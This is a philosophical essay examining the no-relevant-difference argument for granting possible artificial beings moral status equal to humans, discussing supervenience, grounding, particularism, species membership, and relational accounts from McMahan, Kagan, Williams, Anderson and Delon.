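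Rachels's wording can obscure this. In *Why Darwinians Should Support Equal Treatment for Other Great Apes*, he writes that Aristotle's principle requires equal treatment "where, but only where, there are no relevant differences". He means that the principle no longer *requires* equal treatment once there is a relevant difference, not that any relevant difference calls for unequal treatment. There may be other good reasons for equal treatment.

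Schwitzgebel and Garza point out that if rationality is what gives a being moral status, artificial beings with superior rational capacities might merit more consideration than we do. One way to avoid this is to set a threshold of rationality that human beings have already crossed and give everyone above it equal status. A being ten times as rational as Nadia would then have the same status as Nadia. Premise 1 is compatible with this rule, and also with a sliding scale on which more rationality always brings more status, so it does not require people to be equally rational to have equal status.

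### Separate disputes

Because premise 1 is weaker than individualism, an objection can refute individualism without refuting premise 1. Crary objects that individualists must say that people with advanced Alzheimer's disease merit less consideration, other things being equal, because of what the disease has done to them. She thinks that such people merit special care, and that taking advantage of a severely demented patient is particularly vile. An individualist might reply that being easy to exploit is itself one of the patient's characteristics. But even if that reply fails and individualism is false, Crary's objection gives no reason to reject premise 1, because she bases the patient's special claim on a special susceptibility, which is a difference between the patient and people who can look after themselves.

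Successfully defending premise 1 would also do little to establish individualism. Carl Cohen, a philosopher who defended experiments on animals, held that humans whose disabilities prevent them from functioning as moral agents still belong to the moral community. "The issue is one of kind," he wrote, in a passage McMahan quotes. Cohen thinks the kind of being an individual is makes a relevant difference, so he could accept premise 1 without changing his mind. To get from premise 1 to individualism, Rachels and McMahan also have to show that membership in a kind is not a relevant difference.

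## Does the first premise say more than that moral facts depend on other facts?

Even opponents of moral individualism can accept premise 1, but it is stronger than the claim that moral facts depend on other facts, which nearly all moral philosophers accept in some form. If one being has a higher moral status than another, premise 1 also requires a relevant difference between them that explains why.

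### Supervenience, universalizability and like cases

Suppose a bank manager wrongfully embezzles a client's money. Now imagine another theft that matches it exactly in the sum taken, the method, the trust betrayed and every later consequence. It seems impossible for the second theft to be right when the first was wrong. This case, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics*, illustrates the idea that the moral *supervenes* on the non-moral, meaning that two things can't differ morally without also differing in some non-moral way. The philosopher Gideon Rosen calls supervenience the least controversial thesis in metaethics, the study of what moral facts and judgments are, though he rejects one version of it.

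Philosophers took the name from R. M. Hare, who discussed the idea in 1952. Suppose, to adapt his example, that a man calls one act right and another wrong but insists that they are alike in every other respect. We would be puzzled, and if he persisted we might suspect that he didn't understand the words. Hare's explanation was that much of the purpose of moral talk is to teach other people our standards, and that they can learn a standard only if they recognise a pattern in how we apply it.

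Hare called the resulting demand on speakers universalizability. Anyone who calls an act wrong must be ready to say the same of every act she believes to be exactly like it. Unlike supervenience, which concerns moral facts, universalizability concerns judgments, so even someone who denied that moral facts exist could accept it. Hare himself thought moral judgments prescribe conduct rather than describe facts.

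The maxim "treat like cases alike", which Rachels traced to Aristotle, is about how we act. Philosophers call it a principle of formal justice because it leaves open which cases are alike and how we should treat them. A teacher breaks it if she penalises late essays only from students she dislikes. She could follow it and still be unfair, by giving every essay zero. Delon thinks supervenience helps to explain why we ought to treat individuals alike when they are alike in relevant respects.

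### What the premise adds

Suppose a man named Lionel thinks that people born on a Tuesday have a higher moral status than everyone else. He was born on a Friday, and he applies the rule consistently to actual and imaginary people, including himself. His ranking is compatible with supervenience, because the people he ranks differently also differ in a non-moral way. He also satisfies Hare's demand, and by his own standard he treats like cases alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an even starker example of what supervenience allows, a morality that requires everyone to obey one particular person's wishes.

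Supervenience also settles few comparisons between actual beings, because no two are exactly alike and someone like Lionel can always find a difference to cite. Premise 1 rules out his ranking if the day of someone's birth cannot justify a difference in status.

Premise 1 says more than that moral status supervenes on other facts, because it also requires the relevant difference to ground the difference in status. Supervenience is only a pattern in how facts vary together. Every class of facts supervenes on itself. For example, two creatures can't differ in moral status without differing in moral status, but a creature's moral status doesn't ground itself.

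An infallible sign of a difference in status need not explain it either, just as the flagpole's shadow didn't explain the height of the sun. Suppose an omniscient being must exist. If Nadia had a higher status than a trout, this being would have to believe that she did, but only because it was true. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, philosophers now widely agree that supervenience doesn't fully capture the kind of determination they care about.

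Some philosophers distrust talk of grounding because they find it obscure. Rosen (2010) replied that we may presume such talk is intelligible until someone shows otherwise. He added that we would gain a good deal if it were intelligible, because we could then state hypotheses that are otherwise hard to express, such as the hypothesis that words have their meanings in virtue of norms about their correct use.

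A sceptic about grounding could remove it from premise 1 and the argument would still be valid, because the proof requires only that beings who differ in status differ in some relevant respect. But the sceptic would then have to say what makes a difference relevant without appealing to explanation. Without such an account, a difference in what the omniscient being believes about their status would count as a relevant difference, and so would a difference in how a law correctly records it.

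### Actual people and merely possible beings

Premise 1 has to cover beings that may never exist, so we need a way to compare them with actual people like Nadia. Philosophers do this using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. Our world is the actual one. Odile, who has no human ancestors because people built her from raw materials, exists only in some other possible world.

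Weak supervenience compares things only within a single world. It allows one world where the right acts are always those that maximise happiness, and another where they are always those that satisfy Kant's categorical imperative. Strong supervenience also compares things in different worlds, so it rules out this variation.

If moral status supervened only weakly, Odile would have the same status as any human being in her own world who matched her. But human beings there might have a lower status than Nadia has here, so we could not conclude that Odile deserves what Nadia deserves. If an engineer one day builds someone like Odile, this problem will not arise, because that individual and Nadia will belong to the same world.

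Hare's explanation of universalizability gives little support to the strong version. As his critics point out, people can learn our moral standards if we apply them consistently in circumstances much like ours, so we don't need to apply them consistently across every possible world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hare seems to have accepted something like weak supervenience, but not strong supervenience, as a truth guaranteed by our moral concepts.

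The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick gave a better reason. He thought that physical facts contain an "accidental or arbitrary element in which we have to acquiesce", but that we cannot accept such an element in right and wrong. By "arbitrary" he meant unexplained. His view would therefore rule out pain just happening to be bad here but not in a world otherwise exactly like ours.

### Doubts about strong principles

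Nicholas Sturgeon asks what moral facts are supposed to supervene on. The usual answer is the natural facts, but two situations might be alike in every natural respect and still differ morally because of what supernatural beings were doing in them. Another answer is the non-moral facts, but some philosophers think that goodness is pleasantness. On their view, two situations could differ only in how pleasant they were, and that difference would itself be a moral one. If the answer is all facts, the thesis becomes trivial. Sturgeon is a naturalist, which means he thinks that moral facts are natural facts. He accepts that the moral supervenes on the natural for the same reasons that he accepts naturalism, and he thinks philosophers who reject naturalism are free to reject this kind of supervenience too.

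Premise 1 avoids much of this trouble because it doesn't require relevant differences to be natural. But it conflicts with views that identify moral status with some other property. Suppose that having moral status just *is* being able to suffer. A hen can suffer and a stone can't, but this difference can't ground the difference in their status, because the two differences are identical and nothing grounds itself. Someone who holds such a view could accept a slightly amended premise, on which a relevant difference either grounds the difference in status or is identical to it, and this amendment doesn't weaken the argument.

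Rosen's doubt concerns the kind of necessity involved. In *What is normative necessity?* (2020), he argues that the moral does not supervene on the natural with metaphysical necessity. He combines non-naturalism, the view that moral properties are a distinct class that we cannot reduce to natural ones, with Kit Fine's theory that metaphysically necessary truths hold because of the natures of things. On Fine's theory, anything scarlet must be red because of what it is to be red. But if badness is irreducible, it is hard to see how the nature of pain or of badness could guarantee that pain is bad.

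Rosen proposes a weaker connection, normative necessity. A claim is normatively necessary if it would have been true no matter how the non-normative facts had turned out. He thinks the basic principles of ethics are necessary in this sense, although they fail in some remote possible worlds. He suspects that our intuitions about such distant possibilities are unreliable, and that we mistake what is normatively impossible for what is impossible without qualification.

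Anandi Hattiangadi argues that we can coherently conceive of utilitarianism being true in a world with the same non-moral facts as ours, and of Kantianism being true in such a world instead. If what we can conceive is generally possible, there are two possible worlds with the same non-moral facts and different moral ones. In reply, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who has forgotten the atomic number of plutonium. This person can conceive of its being 100 or 110, but shouldn't conclude that one possible plutonium atom has 100 protons and another has 110.

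This reply works well for naturalists, who can say that goodness, like plutonium, has a nature that settles the question. Non-naturalists deny that goodness has such a nature, so Hattiangadi's argument is harder for them to dismiss.

James Dreier objects that Rosen's view makes us morally lucky. On that view, a father's love for his child could have been evil even if all the non-moral facts were the same, and it is hard to believe that the father is lucky it isn't. Rosen replies to Dreier in *The Modal Status of Moral Principles* (2021) by comparing basic moral principles to laws of nature, which many philosophers think could have been different. We already accept unexplained laws of nature, so the comparison answers the complaint that such principles would be unexplained, but it does less to remove the oddity of the father's case.

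### Judging possible beings by our own principles

If Rosen or Hattiangadi is right, a being could be exactly like Nadia in every non-moral respect but have a lower status. Premise 1 would then be false as a claim about all possible beings, unless the moral principles that hold in a being's world count as a relevant difference.

In *Moral Contingency and Moral Supervenience* (2025), Matt Bedke argues that these doubts don't threaten supervenience. Even if basic moral principles vary between worlds, he argues, any such variation entails a descriptive difference. But this would not be enough to save premise 1. A descriptive difference is not necessarily a relevant one, and a difference between two worlds need not be a difference between Nadia and her counterpart that could justify ranking one above the other.

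A simpler solution is to judge every being, actual or possible, by the moral principles that actually hold. If Nadia has full status under those principles because of certain characteristics, so does any possible being with the same characteristics. On Rosen's own account, we should also judge what would have happened by these principles, because the basic principles would have been the same whatever the non-moral facts were. Whether anyone builds Odile is a non-moral fact, so if someone had built her and she did not differ relevantly from Nadia, she would have deserved what Nadia deserves.

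The conclusion concerns only *some* possible artificial beings, so the argument needs only one in a world with our principles. Artificial beings in worlds with other principles may deserve less than we do, or more, and the argument doesn't need to settle which.

A critic may object that this is parochial, because if people in a remote possible world live under different principles, ours don't determine what they deserve there. The objection is correct but matters little here. When we ask what we would owe to an artificial being, we mean one that we might build or meet, and nobody will ever build or meet a being in another possible world. Rosen's and Hattiangadi's doubts are therefore serious objections to strong supervenience but not to the no-relevant-difference argument.

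### The dilemma over "relevant"

Schwitzgebel and Garza deliberately leave "relevant" open, which lets a critic pose a dilemma. If any difference counts as relevant, premise 1 is nearly trivial because any two beings differ somehow, and premise 2 is false because every artificial being differs from every human in being artificial. If only certain differences count, premise 2 is easier to defend, but premise 1 then includes a theory of which differences matter, and people with other theories may reject it.

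The two premises change as follows when we narrow the class of relevant differences.

| Which differences count as relevant | Premise 1 | Premise 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Any difference at all | Trivially true | False |
| Any non-moral difference that other beings could share | Hard to deny, and close to supervenience | False, because being artificial is such a difference |
| Psychological and social differences | Disputed | Plausible |
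| Differences in the capacity to suffer | Widely disputed | True if an artificial being could suffer as we do |

The restriction to differences that other beings could share excludes properties such as being Nadia, which only Nadia can have. If such properties counted, any two beings would differ relevantly because neither is the other. In *Supervenience, Repeatability, & Expressivism* (2020), Emad Atiq argues that philosophers usually state supervenience imprecisely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites him for the suggestion that moral properties supervene on repeatable properties, meaning ones that more than one possible individual can have. Lionel's rule meets the restriction because many people are born on Tuesdays.

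The table also shows how someone might accept the argument for a bad reason. She might accept premise 1 because any two beings differ in some way, and premise 2 because a robot could think and feel as she does. This would be a fallacy, because "relevant" would mean "of any kind" in premise 1 and "psychological" in premise 2.

The third row gives the restriction Schwitzgebel and Garza prefer. On what they call the psycho-social view, a being's body and inner construction matter only through their effects on its psychological and social properties. These properties can be past, present or future, and they include facts about what would have happened, such as that a person would have suffered if someone had treated her differently. A brain-injured patient could therefore have a certain status partly because of what she used to be able to do.

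They give two reasons for this view. First, every well-known modern secular account of moral status appeals only to psychological and social properties. Second, vivid science fiction cases, such as the sentient spaceships in Iain Banks's novels, lead thoughtful readers to care about how a being thinks, feels and treats others rather than what it is made of.

Neither reason is very strong. Most of those accounts were meant to explain the status of humans and animals, so their agreement is weak evidence about beings their authors never considered. And novelists can make a spaceship sympathetic by choosing what to show us. Schwitzgebel and Garza themselves warn that our moral intuitions developed without artificial beings and may fail when applied to them. The psycho-social view may well be true, but it is much more open to dispute than premise 1 appeared to be.

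The argument does not depend on a particular theory of which differences are relevant. We can let "relevant difference" stand for whatever differences ground moral status, without specifying them. Premise 1 then means only that every difference in status rests on some such difference. This reading fits Schwitzgebel and Garza's later description of relevance as a parameter for the reader to set. Premise 1 is still not trivial, because it rules out differences in status that rest on nothing further, but the dispute over which differences matter moves to premise 2.

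Someone can assess premise 2 without settling that dispute. Suppose she is 40 per cent confident that rational capacities ground human status, 40 per cent confident that the capacity for joy and suffering does, and 20 per cent confident that human ancestry does. If she is sure that an artificial being could have both kinds of capacity, she should be 80 per cent confident in premise 2.

### Dancy's particularism

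Moral particularists deny that morality consists of general principles. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, they hold that whether an act is right always depends on how its features combine in the particular context. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of the view, holds that a feature can be a reason for an act in one case and no reason, or even a reason against it, in another. For example, the fact that a remark would make people laugh is usually a reason to make it, but it may be a reason to keep quiet if they would be laughing at a frightened child.

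This seems to threaten premise 1. If rationality can give one being a high status but not another, two equally rational beings might differ in status.

In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), Dancy distinguishes reasons from enabling conditions. If I promised to do something, that is a reason to do it, unless someone forced me to promise. The absence of force is an enabling condition, which allows the promise to be a reason but is not itself an additional reason to keep it.

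Suppose that two creatures, Ida and Otto, can plan ahead equally well, but only Ida cares what happens to her later. A particularist might say that Ida has the higher status because she can plan. On this view, her concern for her future is an enabling condition, which lets her ability to plan ground her status without being part of the ground itself. Otto's ability doesn't ground the same status because he lacks this concern.

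If "grounds" covers only the features that give a being its status, premise 1 is false in this example, because Ida's status comes from her ability to plan, which Otto also has. If "grounds" also covers enabling conditions, premise 1 is true, because Ida cares about her future and Otto does not. So Dancy can accept premise 1 only on the wider reading of "grounds".

The wider reading is also more natural, because premise 1 is about what grounds a *difference* in status. Suppose I strike two identical matches, one in an ordinary room and the other in a room without oxygen. Only the first lights. It lights because I struck it, but I struck both, so oxygen explains the difference. Similarly, Ida's concern for her future can explain why she and Otto differ in status, even if it isn't what gives her the higher status.

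This reading makes premise 2 more demanding. An artificial being has to match a human in the enabling conditions as well as the features they enable, and a particularist won't provide a complete list of either. Perhaps, for example, rationality gives a being full status only if the being is fragile and irreplaceable. Schwitzgebel and Garza answer the objection that artificial beings could be copied by saying that it should be possible to create some as unique and fragile as we are, and that the argument needs only one. The same reply works here, but it would fail if a natural origin were itself an enabling condition, since no artificial being could have one.

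Premise 1 does not commit Dancy to moral principles either. If status supervenes on other properties, there is in theory a complete list of the combinations that bring full status, but the list might be infinitely long and follow no simple pattern. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Margaret Little argues that entries this specific would explain nothing. Dancy thinks that genuine principles must be usable by people. So both can accept the list but deny that its entries are principles. The rule *g*, which assigned a status to every set of relevant facts, could be a list of this kind.

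Particularism complicates the proposal to judge possible beings by our actual principles, since a particularist may think there are no such principles. Cannon (2025), in *Moral Contingentism*, distinguishes two forms of the view that fundamental moral facts could have been different, one particularist and one based on moral laws. Someone who believes in moral laws can apply the actual ones to Odile. A particularist would have to say instead that Nadia's characteristics would still have given Odile full status if Odile had been the one to have them. The argument can proceed if she accepts this, and if she doesn't, it seems reasonable to ask her what would have been different.

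Joseph Raz gives particularists a reason to resist the question. He doubts supervenience because it explains so little. It doesn't identify which facts make an act wrong or guarantee that we can find out. The usual reply is that supervenience unifies many smaller observations, such as the one about the bank manager. Roberts (2023) defends Raz's argument in *The Truth in The Truth in Particularism* and notes that philosophers have hardly ever discussed it. Even if Raz is right about supervenience, his complaint has less force against premise 1, which requires an explanation for each difference in status and not just a pattern.

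Particularism has more serious consequences for the Difference Test. Schwitzgebel and Garza support the test by pointing to human equality, where ancestry and place of birth make no difference to anyone's status. For a particularist, a feature that is irrelevant in one comparison may still matter in another. She could say that it does not matter whether Nadia was conceived in a laboratory, but that it does matter that Odile was built in one. If she also accepts premise 1 on the wider reading, she must believe that some further fact about Odile enables Odile's origin to count, but she may not be able to say what it is.

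## Can species membership or a relationship be the relevant difference?

Piers accepted premise 1 but not moral individualism when he ranked Nadia above Odile because she has human ancestors. He gave no reason to think that ancestry matters, but other people have tried to give one. If any of them succeeds, individualism is false, and premise 2 may be false too, since a being built from raw materials has no human ancestors.

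### The nature of the kind

Babies with anencephaly lack most of the brain and never become conscious. Most people believe it would be seriously wrong to kill such a baby for its organs, even to save several other lives, but many of them would accept killing a healthy pig for the same purpose. The pig can feel and learn and the baby can't, so the baby's own capacities don't explain why people judge the two cases differently.

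Carl Cohen's explanation was that the baby belongs to the right kind. John Finnis, a legal philosopher, writes more exactly that to be a person is "to belong to a kind of being characterized by ...". The baby belongs to such a kind, so Finnis counts it as a person. T. M. Scanlon holds that the beings we can wrong include at least all those of a kind normally capable of "judgment-sensitive attitudes". These are attitudes, such as belief and intention, that a being can revise when it sees reason to.

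McMahan calls this the nature-of-the-kind argument. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Rationality, or some similar capacity, gives a being a high moral status.
2. It is the nature of every human being to have this capacity, even if some never develop it.
3. A being's status depends on its nature, whether or not it has realised that nature.
4. So every human being has a high moral status.

McMahan rejects step 2. The baby is human because of its genome or its ancestry, and it can have these without ever being able to reason. Rationality is therefore typical of human beings but not essential to being one. McMahan denies that a typical property becomes part of an individual's nature just because the individual belongs to the species. Most people are right-handed, for example, but that doesn't make a left-handed woman right-handed by nature.

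McMahan also tests the argument on a case where belonging to a kind would harm someone. Suppose the doctrine of original sin is true, so that every human being is sinful by nature and deserves eternal punishment unless saved by Jesus. Then, for no apparent reason, God creates one woman without original sin, in a society where nobody has heard of Jesus. If her nature is the nature of her kind, she deserves Hell like everyone else. McMahan expects most of us to think that a just God would consider whether she is actually sinful. He suspects that the argument appeals to people mainly because they usually see it used to raise someone's status.

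A defender could reply that punishment is a special case, because what people deserve depends on what they are like or have done, while protection from harm might not. She could also say that belonging to a kind can only improve a being's position. Scanlon's words "at least" are compatible with this. But she would need to explain why a being's kind should matter only when it helps, and none of the three philosophers McMahan quotes seems to explain this.

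Kumar (2008), in *Permissible Killing and the Irrelevance of Being Human*, has a better answer to the objection about typical properties. He grants that it would be absurd for an individual's treatment to depend on statistics, but he denies that claims about a species are statistical. Many of the seeds he sows in his vegetable garden never germinate, but it is still the nature of a seed to grow into a plant, and when one doesn't, we look for something that went wrong. Similarly, he could say that reasoning, unlike being right-handed, belongs to the normal life of a human being.

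McMahan's best-known case against kinds is harder for Kumar. Gene therapy gives a chimpanzee, the Superchimp, the mind of a ten-year-old child. It seems wrong to treat her like any other chimpanzee merely because chimpanzees normally lack such a mind. Kumar suggests that she may belong to a new species, whose norms would then apply to her. But he thinks nobody could tell whether she does without observing a whole population of Superchimps. If she were the only one, we would have to wait for others before we knew how to treat her, even though we could already talk to her. It seems more natural to say that her own capacities are enough for a high status. Defenders of kinds can agree if they claim only that belonging to a rational kind is *sufficient* for that status, not that it is necessary.

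Even if Kumar is right about what species are, he still needs a reason why the norm for a species should determine the status of an individual who will never meet it. Species norms are most clearly relevant to whether a life is going well. Grau (2015), in *McMahan on Speciesism and Deprivation*, discusses a man with cognitive capacities no greater than a dog's and as much well-being as a dog with a good life. On the common-sense view, the man is terribly unfortunate and the dog isn't. McMahan can't easily agree, because he would judge each of them by what that individual's own nature makes possible. Grau thinks we can use both standards, and that the man is deprived by the standard of his species.

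That seems reasonable, but as Grau acknowledges, misfortune and moral status are separate questions. The man may have a claim to more help because he is worse off, just as an injured woman has a claim to more help than her healthy neighbour without having a higher moral status.

A religious defender of human priority might say instead that every human being has a soul and no animal does. Having a soul would be an intrinsic property of each individual, so an individualist could accept it as a relevant difference. McMahan objects that defenders of this view would have to answer questions he thinks they cannot answer satisfactorily, such as when souls first appeared during evolution and what happens to an embryo's soul when the embryo divides into twins.

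### Humanity as a special relation

Scanlon also argues that the mere fact that a being is "of human born" is a strong reason for giving it the same status as other humans. This argument does not depend on the nature of the being's kind. On this view, our tie to the baby with anencephaly is something like a family tie.

McMahan uses his Martians to show how much this differs from the argument about kinds. If the baby's nature gives it a high status, visiting Martians have to respect it as they would any of us. If our relation to the baby is what matters, the Martians might have to spare it for our sake, as they might spare a pet for its owner's sake, but they would not have the kind of reason we have. Scanlon's tie therefore gives only agent-relative reasons. It could justify humans in treating the baby better than a pig, but it could not give the baby a higher status.

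McMahan also doubts that belonging to the same species matters at all. He compares it to belonging to the same race, which he regards as a purely biological relation and a bad basis for loyalty. Sharing a species involves neither the close personal relation between parent and child nor the shared values of a culture. In a passage from *The Ethics of Killing* that Grau quotes, McMahan concedes that he can't wholly exclude the possibility that shared species has some moral significance in itself, but he thinks it could have no more than shared race.

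Loyalty to our species might still be useful if it made us kinder to people with severe disabilities. McMahan thinks the harm would outweigh this benefit, because the same loyalty leads us to ignore the interests of a far greater number of animals. Grau questions this calculation because he favours giving weight to our shared humanity but does not think it excuses most of what we do to animals.

The English philosopher Bernard Williams defended loyalty to humanity more boldly in a lecture shortly before his death in 2003 and in the essay based on it, Williams (2006), *The Human Prejudice*. Many people think that being human makes a basic moral difference, and some philosophers call this view a prejudice like racism. The University of Oregon's *The Human Prejudice*, a notice about the lecture, quotes Williams's reply that these critics are under a "deep misconception", which involves trying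 "to project human attitudes onto the universe".

Williams seems to think that things matter only to someone, so critics are wrong to object that human beings don't matter more from a standpoint that belongs to nobody. Human beings matter more *to us*, and he thinks they don't need to matter more from any wider standpoint. A rescuer who hears that the creature trapped down a well is a human being needs no theory about rational capacities before he helps.

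Williams also had to explain why racists could not defend themselves in the same way. According to *Finding humanity in movie aliens* (2002), The Daily Princetonian's report on his lecture, he said that people who suffer from racism or sexism can speak up for their rights, whereas nobody expects animals ever to do so, and so the only question is how we will treat them. This difference is real, but it is not clear why it should matter so much, since a baby can't speak up either and we can still wrong it. An artificial being might also be able to speak up, in which case Williams's point about animals would not apply to it. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a robot that costs its owner $10 a month to maintain. When he decides to spend the money on a magazine subscription instead, the robot protests that it is as worthy of continued existence as he is.

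Near the end of his essay, Williams considers hostile aliens. In a passage that appears in Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011), he says the only question left would then be "Which side are you on?" He adds that people who hope to justify humanity before "a higher court" will end up deceiving or hating themselves.

Most of us would fight for our own side against invading aliens, but we would have a reason to fight them whatever their species, because they are trying to kill us. We would fight human invaders too, without concluding that their children had a lower moral status than ours. A peaceful alien is a better test. If she lands in a field and asks for water, Williams's question gives us no reason to think that we may kill her for her organs. The aliens could also ask each other the same question and give the opposite answer. Williams's argument may well justify some partiality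 towards human beings, but this partiality looks agent-relative, like a mother's towards her son.

Grau replies on behalf of Williams and others that McMahan's comparison of species membership with race treats "human being" as a purely biological term. In ordinary speech the term means more than that. Someone arguing against nationalism is likely to say "But we are all human beings!", and her point isn't biological. In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Grau also defends Williams against Julian Savulescu, who complains that Williams underestimates how much favouring our own species resembles racism and sexism.

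McMahan answers that if the richer meaning comes from shared language, culture and values, it leaves out people it was supposed to include, since some human beings can't share any of these. Grau responds that they belong to a kind that typically does, which brings back the dispute about kinds. The richer meaning also makes it harder to exclude Odile. If being human in the moral sense depends on more than biology, a woman who grew up among us, speaks our language and shares our jokes might be human in that sense without having any human ancestors.

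### Those who could have been persons

The American philosopher Shelly Kagan thinks that most people who seem to favour their own species really favour persons, by which he means self-conscious and at least minimally rational beings. In a lecture described on the blog Practical Ethics, he pointed out that nobody thinks Superman matters less because he belongs to another species.

This leaves out human beings who are not persons and can't become persons. Kagan suggests that they have a somewhat higher status than animals with similar capacities because they *could have been* persons if their early development had gone normally. He calls these humans modal persons, since philosophers use "modal" for facts about what could or must be so. A dog could never have been a person, because of its genes.

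Kagan's proposal depends on whether an individual could have been a person, not on its species. He considers a human being who lacks the genes for a brain like ours, and supposes that nobody with different genes would have been the same individual. This human being could not have been a person, and Kagan's intuition is that it would have no higher status than an animal with a similar mind. His proposal therefore stretches individualism more than it contradicts it, because it still relies on a fact about the individual, though an unusual one about a life the individual never had.

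In *On 'Modal Personism'*, McMahan calls Kagan's arguments the best defence so far of the moral significance of belonging to the human species, but he still rejects Kagan's proposal. One objection rests on his view, which he admits is controversial, that each of us is essentially a being with the capacity for consciousness, and not a human body. On this view, a body that was never conscious could never have been one of us. So a baby with anencephaly could not have been a person, and neither, he thinks, could most adults with the most severe congenital impairments. The proposal would therefore protect very few of those Kagan meant it to protect.

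McMahan's other objection doesn't depend on this view. Kagan's official definition of a modal person excludes anyone who can still become a person, so a healthy newborn is not a modal person. An unconscious baby with anencephaly can no longer become a person, so on Kagan's assumptions it is a modal person. Other things being equal, it would therefore have a higher status than the healthy newborn, which McMahan finds impossible to believe. Kagan allows that a being with sufficiently higher cognition could count for more anyway. But it is hard to see why losing the possibility of becoming a person should ever be better for one's status than keeping it.

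Kagan mentions that he could widen the category to include potential persons, perhaps giving more weight to those closer to being persons. McMahan describes two results. First, a foetus late in pregnancy is close to becoming a person, so its interests might count for more than those of a severely impaired adult with a similar mind. Most people would reject that. Second, if scientists learned to insert genes that made a dog's brain grow, so that the dog became a person as gradually as a child does, dogs would be potential persons too. The proposal would then no longer set human beings apart.

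One might reply that a child develops by itself while the dog needs outside help. McMahan thinks this is only a difference of degree, since children also need a great deal of help. Kagan could go back to the narrow definition, but McMahan says this would be arbitrary if its only purpose were to avoid these problems. He means that nothing about the excluded beings would justify excluding them.

Kagan hoped to find a reason, deeper than intuition, why it should matter that someone could have been a person. *Pessimism About Motivating Modal Personism* argues that we are unlikely to find one. In most other matters, what could have happened matters little. A woman who could have become a judge has none of a judge's authority. She may have a legitimate complaint if somebody unfairly prevented her from becoming one, and perhaps the people Kagan has in mind similarly have a claim to sympathy and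 help because of what they have lost, but that claim would not require a higher moral status.

### Anderson on living with us

People can also have relationships with members of other species, such as their pets. Anderson argues that what we owe to animals depends heavily on the relations they have, or can have, with human beings, so an animal's capacities alone don't determine which rights it has.

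One of Anderson's examples concerns language. Suppose that chimpanzees and parrots can learn to use words about as well as a toddler, and that some humans will never do better. Each of these humans has a right to be taught a language, but it would be absurd to say that every parrot does. An individualist has a good reply, which Anderson thinks is partly right. Humans need language to live among other people, while parrots get on well without it. An individualist can therefore treat them differently because their interests differ, even though their capacity is the same.

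Her next example is harder to explain in this way. Suppose a pod of dolphins, at least as intelligent as toddlers, will starve because its food supply has collapsed. The dolphins need food as badly as a starving toddler would. We might feed them out of sympathy, or to protect the ocean's ecology. Anderson thinks the toddler would have a *right* to be fed by us, but denies that each dolphin does. She argues that a right to be provided for makes sense only within a society that can decide who has to provide. The toddler joined such a society by being born to one of its members. Pets, farm animals and zoo animals have also become members in a way, because people took them in and left them with no other means of support.

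Some claims depend on what an action means among human beings. A woman with advanced Alzheimer's disease suffers an indignity if her nurses leave her naked and make her eat from a bowl on the floor, even if she can no longer notice. Dressing a dog and feeding it with a spoon would make fun of the dog, not dignify it.

These examples persuasively explain differences in *rights*, but they do not show a difference in moral status. Anderson herself says that domesticated animals have more extensive rights than wild ones without being morally superior or having more valuable capacities. Only house-trained pets may roam the house, simply because nobody can live with the mess the others would make.

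Anderson's strongest claim is about rats and mice that live in human houses. They have minds as complex as those of many animals we protect, but their interests conflict with ours and they can't learn to accommodate us. She describes our relation to them as permanent war. She concludes that this greatly reduces the consideration we owe them, and that we may kill them, even painfully if there is no other way. She writes that moral considerability "depends, deeply, on the kind of relations they can have with us".

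An individualist might answer that we may defend our homes against rats without ranking them lower, just as we may defend ourselves against a man with a dangerous delusion. Anderson replies that the interests at stake are too unequal for this answer to work. Droppings in the bedroom are a nuisance, but a painful death is terrible for the rat, so if we gave the rat's interests their full weight, they would outweigh ours. This is a powerful point against anyone who is sure that we may poison rats. Someone less sure could accept her comparison and conclude that we should stop, or at least find a less painful method.

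Anderson also uses "considerability" for what *humans* owe to an animal. Martians who had never shared a house with rats would not be at war with them, so on her account they might owe the rats more than we do. Considerability in this sense differs from moral status understood as reasons that apply to everyone, so Anderson's claim about what people owe rats and McMahan's claim about moral status could both be right.

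### Do relations give everyone a reason?

Delon tries to answer McMahan on McMahan's own terms by showing that relations can give agent-neutral reasons. He gives two arguments, one from vulnerability and one from what he calls reasonable partiality.

A being's vulnerability depends on its surroundings as well as its makeup. A vase's fragility, by contrast, depends only on how it is made, so an exact copy would be equally fragile anywhere. Two animals can be exactly alike, yet only one may be vulnerable because it is in a place where it can't feed or protect itself. Delon says that everyone has a reason to protect the vulnerable animal and owes this protection to the animal itself. If so, part of its moral status depends on something outside it.

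But suppose twin sisters are alike in every intrinsic respect, and one is sitting on a beach while the other is drowning. Everyone on the beach has a reason to throw a rope to the drowning sister, and they owe it to her. Nobody would say that her moral status rose when she fell in. Both sisters have the same claim to be kept from drowning, but only one needs anyone to act on it. McMahan can say the same about vulnerable animals. Their capacity to suffer gives everyone a reason to prevent their suffering, and their surroundings determine what that reason requires of us.

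We have to compare animals that stand to lose equally much to see whether dependence raises a being's status. Suppose a Martian finds a pet mouse and a wild mouse in a trap and has time to free only one. The mice are equally frightened, and each would live as long and as well as the other if freed. The pet's owner has died, so nobody would grieve for it. If being a pet gave the mouse a higher status, the Martian ought to free the pet. It seems more plausible that he could toss a coin. If the pet would soon starve outdoors, he might also have to take it somewhere safe, but only because it would otherwise come to harm.

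Delon's argument from partiality starts from the idea that people may reasonably favour those close to them, because close relationships help everyone in them to flourish. Parents can look after their children only with other people's support, which includes schools, health care and acceptance that parents put their own children first. So a parent's agent-relative reason to care for her child gives everyone else a reason to help her do so. Delon adds that others owe this support to the child as well as to the parent. An owner who neglects her cat wrongs the cat, and anyone has a reason to prevent this or at least to blame her.

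I owe it to Delon—

or to anyone else to whom I have made a promise—to keep my word, and everybody has a reason not to stop me. Yet my promise doesn't give him a higher moral status than people to whom nobody has promised anything. The duty to support parents seems similar. It protects a relationship, and it would protect the same relationship between any other parent and child.

Delon could reply that a being's status is just the set of obligations that people have towards it, so anything that adds to the set changes the status. But "status" would then mean everything we owe someone at a given moment, and a person's status would rise when we made them a promise or when they fell into the sea and needed rescue.

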